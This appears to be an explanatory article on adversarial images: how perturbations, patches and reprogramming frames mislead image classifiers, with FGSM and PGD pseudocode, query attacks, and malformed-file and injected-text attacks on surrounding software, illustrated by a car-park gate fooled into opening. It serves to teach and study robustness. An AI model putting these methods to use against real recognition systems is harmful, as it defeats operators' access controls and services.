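# Adversarial images: how crafted pictures mislead image recognition and trigger bugs in the software around it

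## What is an adversarial image, and where can a picture attack a recognition program?

An adversarial image is a valid picture whose pixels were chosen to make a model, usually a trained neural network, give a wrong output. The attacker typically starts with an ordinary photograph that the model labels correctly and adds a change, called the perturbation, that is too faint for a person to notice but makes the model return a different label. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) write x′ = x + δ, where x is the original picture, δ the perturbation and x′ the adversarial image, and require that f(x) ≠ f(x′), where f is the classifier. The wider term "adversarial examples" also covers sound recordings, texts and program files.

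A recognition program contains a model, code that opens the picture file before the model runs, and code that acts on the result afterwards. A picture can do damage in any of these places. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) covers attacks on machine learning in its taxonomy but leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity. This distinction is less useful to people who run such programs, because both kinds of attack can come in through the same camera or upload form.

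### From the file to the gate

A car park might have a camera at its gate that photographs each arriving vehicle and sends the picture as a JPEG file to a computer. A program on the computer sorts the vehicle into one of 1,000 classes, looks up what the gate should do for that class, reads the number plate, and writes the class and the plate to a database. The gate opens immediately for an ambulance, but it opens for a minivan only if the owner has paid.

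The picture arrives as a string of bytes. A header gives the width, height and type of compression, and the compressed picture follows. Code called the decoder turns these bytes into an array of pixels. For a camera with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 255, the array holds about 6.2 million numbers. The people who build the gate rarely write the decoder themselves. It comes with the software they install, which is large. In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) measured three popular neural-network frameworks and found that one of them, Caffe, had about 127,000 lines of code and depended on 137 other packages, including image libraries.

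The program then preprocesses the picture by shrinking and cropping it to the size the network takes, often 224 × 224 pixels, and rescaling the colour values. At that size, about 150,000 numbers remain, one fortieth of what the camera recorded. This step has no standard method. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the documentation of a widely used collection of models, warns that the right preprocessing depends on how a model was trained, that it can differ even between versions of the same model's weights, and that mistakes can lead to incorrect outputs.

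The network performs arithmetic in a fixed order. Each layer multiplies its input by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. ResNet-50, a common classifier in PyTorch's collection, has 25.6 million weights and needs roughly four billion operations per picture. Its last layer outputs 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The position of the highest logit is the class index, a whole number from 0 to 999. Many programs also pass the logits z through the softmax function, which replaces each zᵢ with exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The resulting scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the ranking of the classes stays the same.

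The program gets the label by looking up the index in a table of classes. In the table for ImageNet, the photo collection on which PyTorch reports the accuracy of its classifiers, 656 stands for a minivan and 407 for an ambulance. At the gate, the programmer has added a column of actions to that table. The lookup and everything after it are application code, not part of the network.

Image recognition programs make mistakes even without an attacker. With PyTorch's better set of weights, ResNet-50 ranks the correct class first for 80.9 per cent of the ImageNet test pictures, so it mislabels nearly one in five. An adversarial image causes a mistake that somebody deliberately looked for and can produce at will.

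### Adversarial images, malformed images and hostile content

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes every learning system in use as a sequence of four steps: collecting input, processing it digitally, running the model, and passing the output to a person or another system that acts on it. At the gate, each step handles data that a stranger in a car has supplied.

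An adversarial image takes effect in the network. Suppose a minivan driver who hasn't paid gets the camera to deliver pixels for which the highest logit is number 407, the index for "ambulance". The file is valid, the decoder works correctly, and every instruction runs as the programmer wrote it. Only the index is wrong, so the gate opens for the minivan as it would for an ambulance.

A malformed image is an image file whose bytes are crafted to trigger a bug in the code that reads it. It takes effect in the decoder, before the network has computed anything, and what the picture shows, if anything, is irrelevant. A gate gets its pictures from its own camera and not from the public. Xiao and colleagues say that a closely coupled camera like this lowers the risk, but that an attacker may still tamper with the sensor, or work out how the camera communicates with its server and then send files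 to the server directly.

Hostile content is text or a code in the picture that the program recognises correctly but that does harm in the software that uses the program's output. For example, the driver might replace the number plate with a board whose lettering ends in a database command. The plate reader transcribes the board correctly, and the harm occurs if the application code then pastes the transcript into its own database command. A more accurate reader would not prevent the attack, since it would transcribe the board more faithfully.

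These names refer to the cause of an attack because different causes can have the same outcome. Xiao and colleagues found bugs that could let a malformed image overwrite the classification result in memory, so the gate would open for an "ambulance" even though nobody had computed a perturbation. Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) add in *Summoning Demons* that such a bug can affect more than an adversarial image does. A perturbation affects the result for the picture that carries it, but a write to the wrong place in memory can also corrupt data supplied by other, honest users.

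### What a perturbation can and cannot change in a running program

Three lines of simplified code are enough to show the difference:

```
index = argmax(network(pixels))
label, action = table[index]
if action == "open": open_gate()
```

Control flow is the order in which a program executes its instructions, including which branch it takes. Here the program runs line by line until the third line, where it either opens the gate or doesn't. Data flow is the path of a value from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. The pixels flow into `index`, `index` selects `action` from the table, and `action` determines whether the gate opens. So a stranger's pixels influence the control flow only at this branch, and only through the table.

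Memory corruption is a write outside the memory that the program has set aside for a value. A careless decoder might contain these two lines:

```
row = reserve(4000)
copy(from=file, to=row, length=4 * file.width)
```

The first line sets aside 4,000 bytes, enough for a row of 1,000 pixels at four bytes each. The second takes the width from the file's header, which the attacker wrote. If the header gives a width of 5,000, the program copies 20,000 bytes, and the last 16,000 overwrite whatever follows `row` in memory. That may be another value, such as `index`, in which case the data change but the control flow does not. It may also be the address where the processor continues, in which case the attacker can make the program run instructions of their choice. Stevens and colleagues note that an attacker may prefer the weaker attack, which changes only data, because it attracts less attention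 than taking over the machine.

An adversarial image causes nothing of this kind inside the network, because every input passes through the same layers of calculation. Xiao and colleagues noticed this while searching for bugs with fuzzers, tools that run a program on many randomly altered inputs. A coverage-based fuzzer keeps the inputs that make the program execute new code and builds further inputs from them. In a classifier for handwritten digits, almost all images took the same execution path, so the fuzzer found few inputs to keep and could miss even a simple error such as a division by zero.

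The remark appears in a discussion section, without a count, and concerns a small classifier. The explanation still applies to any plain feed-forward network, because the sequence of layers is fixed before the network receives a picture. It applies less strictly to object detectors, which return a varying number of boxes. PyTorch's own detection example discards boxes with a score below 0.9 and loops over the labels of the rest, so the picture determines how many times the loop runs.

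A perturbation changes numbers inside the model, and the gate's program branches on them only afterwards, in application code. The attacker can therefore choose only among paths the programmer has already written. If the table has no row that opens the gate unconditionally, no perturbation can add one. But the program does not crash or show an error message, so the operator has no technical sign that anything went wrong.

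### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Claims about adversarial images mean little without a threat model, a statement of the conditions under which an attack or defence is supposed to work.

Attacks differ partly in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the program outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a class the attacker chose in advance. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls these error-generic and error-specific attacks. With 1,000 classes, the untargeted attacker has 999 acceptable results and the targeted attacker has one. The driver of the minivan needs a targeted attack if only ambulances enter free, but an untargeted attack is enough for someone who just wants a false entry in the database.

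Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its weights. Few real attackers have that knowledge, but the main reason to study this case, according to NIST, is that it tests a system against the worst adversary it could meet. In a black-box attack, the attacker either queries the model and sees only its outputs, or works on a substitute model and hopes that the result carries over. NIST reports that recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to an online service, but at a car park each query means driving up to the barrier, so the attacker is likelier to use a substitute model there.

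A substitute can be useful even when it is trained on less data than the program it imitates. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) tested this on programs that detect malicious PDF files. The attacker had 100 sample files, a fifth of the number used to train the detector, and the detector's verdicts on them. Attacks computed on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge of the detector. The attacker did know the type of classifier and which features of a file it counted, so the experiment falls between white-box and black-box, in the range NIST calls grey-box.

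The remaining part is the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by some norm. The two most common norms are L∞, the largest change to any single colour value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, and L2, the Euclidean length of the perturbation, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²). They can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Suppose a picture has 224 × 224 pixels, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, a common budget, makes a faint change with an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 12. Turning a single pixel from black to white instead gives an L∞ norm of 1 but an L2 norm of only 1.7. A model that withstands every change within a budget set by one norm may therefore fail easily under a budget set by the other.

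Neither norm measures what people notice. Machado and colleagues explain that researchers commonly use them because it is hard to define a measure of human vision.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) raises the more basic objection that an attacker can change pixels after capture only with access to the inside of the system, which ordinary information security already prevents. It argues that changes to real objects in front of the lens are much more realistic. The objection is sound for the car park gate, where the driver controls the paint, stickers and plate. A sticker exceeds any small L∞ limit, so robustness measured at 8/255 is little evidence of how well the gate will resist attack. The textbook goes too far when it applies the same reasoning to pictures that users upload to a cloud service. It considers an intruder between an honest user and the server, but the attacker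 may be the user, who can set every pixel before uploading.

### The first papers

NIST traces the earliest instances of such attacks to 1988, and dates the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found the method that most later attacks build on, which is to compute how changes to the input affect the model's output and alter the input accordingly. Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten 3 until a simple linear classifier classified it as a 7, though it only weakly resembled one. Their small neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but only because the output was almost flat in many places, which gave the search no direction. A modified search that also moved towards typical harmless samples got around this. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied deep networks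 for photographs and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 norm, that produced a label of their choice. They altered pictures of quite different things until the network AlexNet labelled them all "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps of a colour value. In another test they altered photographs of cars until a classifier no longer recognised them as cars. They also reported that their adversarial images often misled networks other than the one used to compute them, which is why an attacker who has only a substitute model may still succeed.

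## How is a picture computed that a network misclassifies?

An attacker who knows a network's weights can compute an adversarial image with the same mathematics used to train the network. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the output is. For a classifier, this is usually the cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax score of the correct class y. The loss is close to 0 when p_y is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

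An untargeted attack is therefore an optimisation problem, in which θ stands for the weights:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every colour value i.

The first condition is the perturbation budget, and the second keeps the result a valid picture. For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a class t and minimises L(θ, x + δ, t), or maximises t's logit minus the highest other logit. Maximising only t's logit may not be enough, because the others can rise with it. In the car park example, x is the photograph of the minivan and t is 407, the index for "ambulance".

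### A worked example with a linear model

The problem has an exact solution for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. A perturbation δ changes this score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Each term is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, so the best perturbation is δ = ε · sign(w). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the score then rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of inputs. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, even though each colour value still changes by only ε.

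Suppose a picture has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, the average absolute weight m is 0.001, and ε is 2/255, or about 0.0078. If the attacker changes each value by ε, with the same sign as its weight, the score shifts by εmn, or about 1.18. If the attacker picks the signs at random, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The shift is then zero on average, and its typical size is εm√n, or about 0.003, if all weights have the same magnitude. The aligned changes shift the score about 388 times as much as random ones typically do, although both change every colour value by two steps out of 255.

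A shift of 1.18 changes the label only if the correct class had a small enough lead. If the score is the lead of one logit over another, the shift multiplies the ratio of the two softmax scores by e^1.18, or about 3.3. With a budget of 8/255, the shift is 4.7 and the factor exceeds 100. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the aligned perturbation on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of digits. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

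### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not linear, but for a small enough change its loss is approximately so:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

The gradient ∇ₓL now takes the place of the weights w, and the best perturbation under the approximation follows as before:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target class t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

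Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph, with ε equal to one step of an 8-bit colour value. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture, a panda that the network then labelled "gibbon". In larger tests in the same 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, a small neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered MNIST digits at ε = 0.25, and gave its wrong answers an average softmax score of 97.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, the error rate was 87 per cent at ε = 0.1.

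The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) reports that FGSM causes an error rate of about 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet for any ε from 2/255 to 32/255. Making ε sixteen times as large therefore barely helps the attacker, probably because the gradient at the original picture is a poor predictor of the loss that far away. FGSM is useful when an attacker or researcher needs many adversarial images quickly and can accept that some fail.

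### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. A step may lead out of the permitted region, so the program moves the picture back to the nearest point inside it. This correction is called projection, and the method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although in an untargeted attack it climbs the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

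xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where α is the length of a step and Π the projection. Under an L∞ budget, the projection only has to clip each colour value separately:

```
x_adv = x + random_noise(-eps, eps)
repeat 20 times:
    g = gradient(loss(network(x_adv), y), x_adv)
    x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(g)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - eps, x + eps)
    x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
```

Suppose a colour value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. If the search starts at the original value and the gradient is positive every time, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, so clipping puts it back to 108. Starting from random points instead lets the attacker run the search several times and keep the best result.

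Mądry and colleagues compared attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on adversarial images to make it harder to fool. It classified 87.3 per cent of the unaltered test pictures correctly. The attacks could change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. FGSM reduced the accuracy to 56.1 per cent, PGD with 7 iterations to 50.0 per cent, and PGD with 20 iterations to 45.8 per cent. Testing only with FGSM would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

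Such a climb can get stuck on a low peak when a much higher one exists elsewhere. To find out how often that happens, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The searches ended at peaks that were far apart but had almost the same loss. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that their search may have missed isolated higher peaks. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use no gradients.

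PGD is the standard choice when the budget is fixed and the question is whether any perturbation within it changes the label.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

An attacker may instead want the smallest perturbation that produces a particular label. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem this way in 2013. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for a version that standard optimisation programs can solve reliably, and arrived at this one:

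minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Here Z stands for the logits. The first term keeps the perturbation small. In the second, f is positive as long as another class has a larger logit than the target class t, and it falls as the gap narrows. With κ = 0, f stops falling once t's logit equals the largest of the others. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until t's logit is 5 larger, which makes the mistake more decisive but requires a larger perturbation. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest c at which the attack still succeeds.

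They keep the colour values between 0 and 1 without clipping by writing each one as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) and optimising over wᵢ. Since tanh only takes values between −1 and 1, every wᵢ yields a valid colour value. Finally, they round each colour value to the nearest multiple of 1/255. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation, so if necessary they repair the result by changing individual values.

In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST digits with randomly chosen target classes, this objective succeeded for 100 per cent of the pictures with logits and 44 per cent with softmax scores. Near the original picture, the softmax score of the target class is close to zero and hardly changes. The gradient of one objective based on softmax scores was about a millionth at the original picture and about a half at the nearest adversarial image, so no single value of c suited the whole search.

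Carlini and Wagner tested targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the classifier Inception v3 had labelled correctly, with random target classes and no limit on the size of the change. FGSM produced the target label for 2 per cent of the pictures, an earlier iterative version of FGSM for 99 per cent, and their own L∞ attack for 100 per cent. The average L∞ change was 0.01 for the iterative method and 0.006 for theirs, or about one and a half steps out of 255. They also write that they can produce any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each colour value, but their averages support this only for untargeted attacks, which needed a change of 0.004, or one step.

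Their L2-norm attack is 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones but takes at most a few minutes per picture. It suits an attacker who has time and wants a specific label with as little visible change as possible, or a researcher who wants to know how small a change can produce a wrong label.

### Transfer from a substitute model

All these methods need the network's weights, which the operator of a gate or an online service normally keeps secret. A transfer attack instead computes the picture on a substitute model, without first querying the target network.

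How well images computed on one network mislead another depends on how similar the two networks are. Mądry and colleagues attacked their hardened CIFAR-10 network with PGD images computed on other networks. Images from a second copy, trained separately in the same way, lowered its accuracy from 87.3 to 64.2 per cent. Images from a copy trained in the ordinary way lowered it only to 86.0 per cent.

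Newer tests on ImageNet often compare two families of networks. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, while a vision transformer cuts the picture into tiles and computes how each tile relates to the others. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025) includes results for two established attacks that used a vision transformer to compute their images. That transformer misclassified 99.4 per cent of the images. Other transformers misclassified 21.5 to 66.3 per cent of them, ordinary convolutional networks 13.5 to 37.3 per cent, and convolutional networks with adversarial training 7.5 to 16.1 per cent.

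An attacker can also compute the perturbation on several substitute networks at once, so that it depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), four existing ensemble attacks had average success rates of 19 to 31 per cent against nine vision transformers and 21 to 42 per cent against eight convolutional networks. The paper uses these attacks as baselines for a new method that does better, so the figures show what established tools can achieve rather than the limit of what is possible.

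Transfer can work much better in a narrow field. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-imaging classifiers, reports transfer success rates of 84.5 to 100 per cent against vision transformers and 52.8 to 95.4 per cent against convolutional networks, depending on the dataset. An operator therefore cannot rely on the low ImageNet figures. If the operator's model is a slightly adapted version of a published one, the original is likely to be a good substitute for it.

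Attacks that aim for a specific label are far harder to transfer to other networks than attacks that aim for any mistake. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, allows 10 iterations for an untargeted attack and 300 for a targeted one. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), the best method produced the chosen ImageNet label in 85.5 per cent of attempts on the model used to compute the attack, but in at most 1.4 per cent on four other networks. These attacks work on the concept that a picture shows rather than on individual colour values, so their figures are only a rough guide to small perturbations. Even so, the minivan driver, who needs the label "ambulance", is unlikely to succeed with a substitute that differs much from the gate's own model.

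These experiments all use research classifiers, so they are weak evidence about commercial services, whose models, training data and preprocessing an attacker may not be able to imitate.

### Queries that return scores

An attacker who can query the real model does not need a substitute. Many services return a score with each label, so the attacker can try a change to the picture and keep the change if the score of the correct class falls.

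The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, does little more than this. Under an L∞ budget it proceeds as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers the colour values by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each of the three colours, pick +ε or −ε at random and apply it to the whole square.
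3. Send the picture to the model. If the lead of the correct class over the runner-up has shrunk, keep the change, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with squares that become smaller over time, until the label changes or the queries run out.

On a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the squares are 50 pixels wide at first and 35 after ten rounds. The attack always changes every colour value by the full ε, as the best perturbation does in the linear example. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters cover small square areas. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50. When they changed the same number of scattered pixels with random signs, the attack needed 401 queries on average. Squares with random signs needed 153, and squares with one sign per colour needed 73. With VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, the median was one query, so the random stripes alone were enough for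 at least half of the pictures.

The Square Attack uses no gradient, so it also works on networks whose gradients are misleading, a problem called gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network that the Mądry group had trained against L∞ perturbations. They used L2 perturbations with a budget of 2.0. After PGD with 100 random starts, the network still classified 59.8 per cent of the digits correctly. The Square Attack reduced this to 16.7 per cent in a single run. The conjecture that PGD is about as good as any gradient attack may well hold, but PGD's low success rate here did not mean that the network was robust. This is one reason why AutoAttack, a standard test of defences, includes the Square Attack.

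Later methods have reduced the number of queries only moderately. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), a new attack called RIBA needed 107 queries on average against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and the Square Attack needed 147. Both succeeded on every picture. The way the target was trained makes a larger difference. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested the Square Attack against two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, using only 50 pictures, and the attack succeeded on 56 to 70 per cent of them. For most pictures on the larger classifier, the attack either succeeded in fewer than 100 iterations or had still not succeeded at the iteration limit, so an attacker would have gained little by continuing past 100.

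### Queries that return only a label

When a system only opens a gate or keeps it shut, an attacker sees the decision but no score. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack for this case, which starts with a picture that the model already mislabels and gradually brings it closer to the original. For an untargeted attack, the starting picture is the original mixed with enough random noise to change the label. For a targeted attack, it is any picture of the target class, such as a photograph of an ambulance.

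Each round begins with a binary search. The program mixes the current picture and the original in equal parts and has the network label the result. If the label is still wrong, the program tries a mixture closer to the original. If the label is correct, it tries one further away. After a few queries it has a picture just on the wrong side of the boundary between the two labels.

The program normally can't learn anything about the gradient from a label, but at the boundary the smallest change to the picture can flip the label. The program sends the network about 100 copies of the picture, each with a small change in a random direction u_b, and records φ_b = +1 if the copy is still mislabelled and −1 if it is not. The average (1/B) Σ φ_b u_b, where B is the number of copies, points roughly in the direction of the gradient. The program takes a step in that direction, away from the boundary,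 and halves the step if the picture is no longer mislabelled. It then begins the next round with another binary search.

On 100 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-50, the median L∞ distance of an untargeted attack was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007, or less than two steps out of 255, after 20,000. For a targeted attack, the distances were 0.329, 0.219 and 0.091. Even after 20,000 queries, the targeted attack changed some colour values by 23 steps, which a person may well notice. NIST says that recent query-based methods need fewer than 1,000 queries. That fits many untargeted attacks, but it would be too optimistic for an attacker who needs one specific label out of a thousand and receives no scores.

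The table gives untargeted results under the L∞ norm. For HopSkipJump, the last column shows the number of queries after which Chen and colleagues measured the success rate.

| Attack | Model sees | Target | Budget | Success | Queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | scores returned | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 100% | mean 73, median 11 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
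| Square Attack | scores returned | Inception v3, ImageNet | 0.05 | 99.7% | mean 197, median 24 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Square Attack | scores returned | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 100% | mean 147, median 67 | *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* |
| RIBA | scores returned | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 100% | mean 107, median 50 | *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* |
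| HopSkipJump | label only | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | about 70% | 1,000 | Chen and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | label only | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 16/255 | about 50% | 1,000 | Chen and colleagues |

Query limits slow such attacks but don't necessarily stop them. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would take about eleven minutes. They also note that an operator can watch for large numbers of nearly identical pictures and treat them as fraud.

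### Universal perturbations and patches

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. Machado and colleagues distinguish these from universal perturbations, which an attacker computes once and can add to any picture from a collection. The linear example shows why such a thing is possible. Its best perturbation, ε · sign(w), contains the weights but not the picture, so for a linear model it is the same for every picture. In a deep network the gradient differs from picture to picture, and the attacker has to look for a compromise. One way is to run PGD with a single δ and many sample pictures, and to follow the gradient of their average loss:

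maximise (1/N) Σⱼ L(θ, xⱼ + δ, yⱼ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

A perturbation designed to work on many pictures is usually weaker on any one of them than a perturbation made for that picture. But the attacker does not need to know the picture in advance, which matters when a camera takes it seconds before the program classifies it.

A patch uses the same idea, but the attacker changes only a small area of the picture and can change the colours there by any amount. In the linear example, a patch that covers 5 per cent of a mid-grey picture contains about 7,500 colour values, and each can move by 0.5. The score can then shift by 7,500 × 0.5 × 0.001, or almost 3.8, about three times as much as when every value in the picture moves by 2/255.

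To make a patch that works anywhere in a picture, the attacker pastes it into many sample pictures at random positions, sizes and angles, computes the average gradient for the target class, and uses it to change only the patch. For a printed patch, the random variations should also include changes in lighting and colour. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) cites a patch from 2017 that makes many models output a single class, such as "toaster", when it is in the camera's view. A patch is easy to see, so the attacker relies on people taking it for a sticker or a decoration.

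### Adversarial reprogramming

Elsayed and colleagues used a single added pattern to make a classifier carry out a different task. This is more ambitious than forcing one wrong label, because the task has a correct answer for each new picture.

Their first task was to count squares. They generated pictures of 36 × 36 pixels that contained between one and ten white squares, and placed each one in the middle of a larger picture of 299 × 299 pixels. The rest of the larger picture, more than 98 per cent of its area, was a coloured frame that stayed the same every time. They assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the ten possible counts, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

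The frame is P = tanh(W ⊙ M). W holds an adjustable number for each colour value, and the mask M is 0 in the middle and 1 elsewhere. The complete input is X̃ + P, where X̃ is the small picture on an empty background. Elsayed and colleagues then adjusted W by gradient descent to minimise

−log P(h(y) | X̃ + P) + λ‖W‖²,

where h(y) is the ImageNet label assigned to the correct answer y, and the second term discourages extreme values. This is a targeted attack with a universal perturbation, except that the target label changes with the content of the small picture. The weights of the network stay as they are.

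They tried this on six ImageNet classifiers. With the right frame, the classifiers counted the squares correctly in 97.6 to 99.99 per cent of 100,000 pictures. With other frames, they correctly classified 95.0 to 97.5 per cent of MNIST digits and 58.6 to 69.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The test pictures were not used to compute the frames, so memorisation alone cannot explain the results.

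Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the frame only redirects an ability to detect lines and shapes that ImageNet classifiers have already learned. They shuffled the pixels of the digits so that they no longer looked like anything, and accuracy remained at about 97 per cent, so the images need not resemble ordinary photographs. Training still matters in most cases. With random weights, five of the six networks reached only 10 to 45 per cent on the digits, though one reached 93 per cent. Adversarial training made hardly any difference, unsurprisingly, since it prepares a network for small perturbations and the frame is a very large one.

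A linear model would resist reprogramming. Its score is the sum of a part that depends on the small picture and a part that depends on the frame, so the frame can favour one answer for all pictures but cannot change how the model processes them. Reprogramming therefore relies on networks being nonlinear over large changes to the input, although FGSM works because they are nearly linear over small ones.

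Elsayed and colleagues see a risk that people will use such frames to get free computation from public services, or to make a service do tasks its operator forbids. Their experiments assume full access to the weights, so they do not show that the attack would work on a service that keeps its model secret. The researchers also point out that the attack gives no access to the host computer. The network runs the same layers as before, and the attacker interprets the label "ostrich" as ten.

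## Why do trained networks make these mistakes?

Researchers can compute adversarial images reliably, but they do not agree on why trained networks misclassify them. Early on, researchers speculated that the causes were overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A network overfits when it memorises accidental details of its training pictures instead of learning what the pictures in each class have in common. Overfitting alone would give each network its own randomly scattered weak spots, so it does not explain well why adversarial images transfer between networks, and especially why different networks often give the same image the same wrong label.

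### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are too linear rather than too nonlinear, so small aligned changes add up much as they do in the linear example above. Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train.

This explains why FGSM works and why the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact size. When Goodfellow and colleagues altered an image of a digit by increasing amounts along the FGSM direction, the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of ε. An ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1 per cent of the adversarial MNIST images computed against it, so quirks of single networks are unlikely to be the cause.

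To explain transfer, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier. They computed adversarial digits on a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near stored reference points. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. The RBF network's errors matched the deep network's 54.3 per cent of the time, while random guesses among the nine wrong digits would match about 11 per cent of the time. The linear classifier's higher rate supports the linear explanation, but the RBF network is very nonlinear and still matched surprisingly often. The group acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

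*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but proposed a different one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested the linear explanation's central assumption. Many networks consist of linear pieces that join at kinks, and the paper computed exactly where the kinks lie on the line from a picture to its adversarial version. It found more kinks in the FGSM direction than in random directions and presented this as a refutation. That conclusion is too strong, because a function can have many slight kinks and still rise almost in a straight line. The result does rule out the literal version of the explanation, in which the picture and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece.

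The linear explanation is also incomplete. It explains how faint changes can add up, but not why training makes a network so sensitive to faint patterns.

### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that the faint patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

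E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Some features help a network classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the picture. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does nothing to stop a network from relying on these features.

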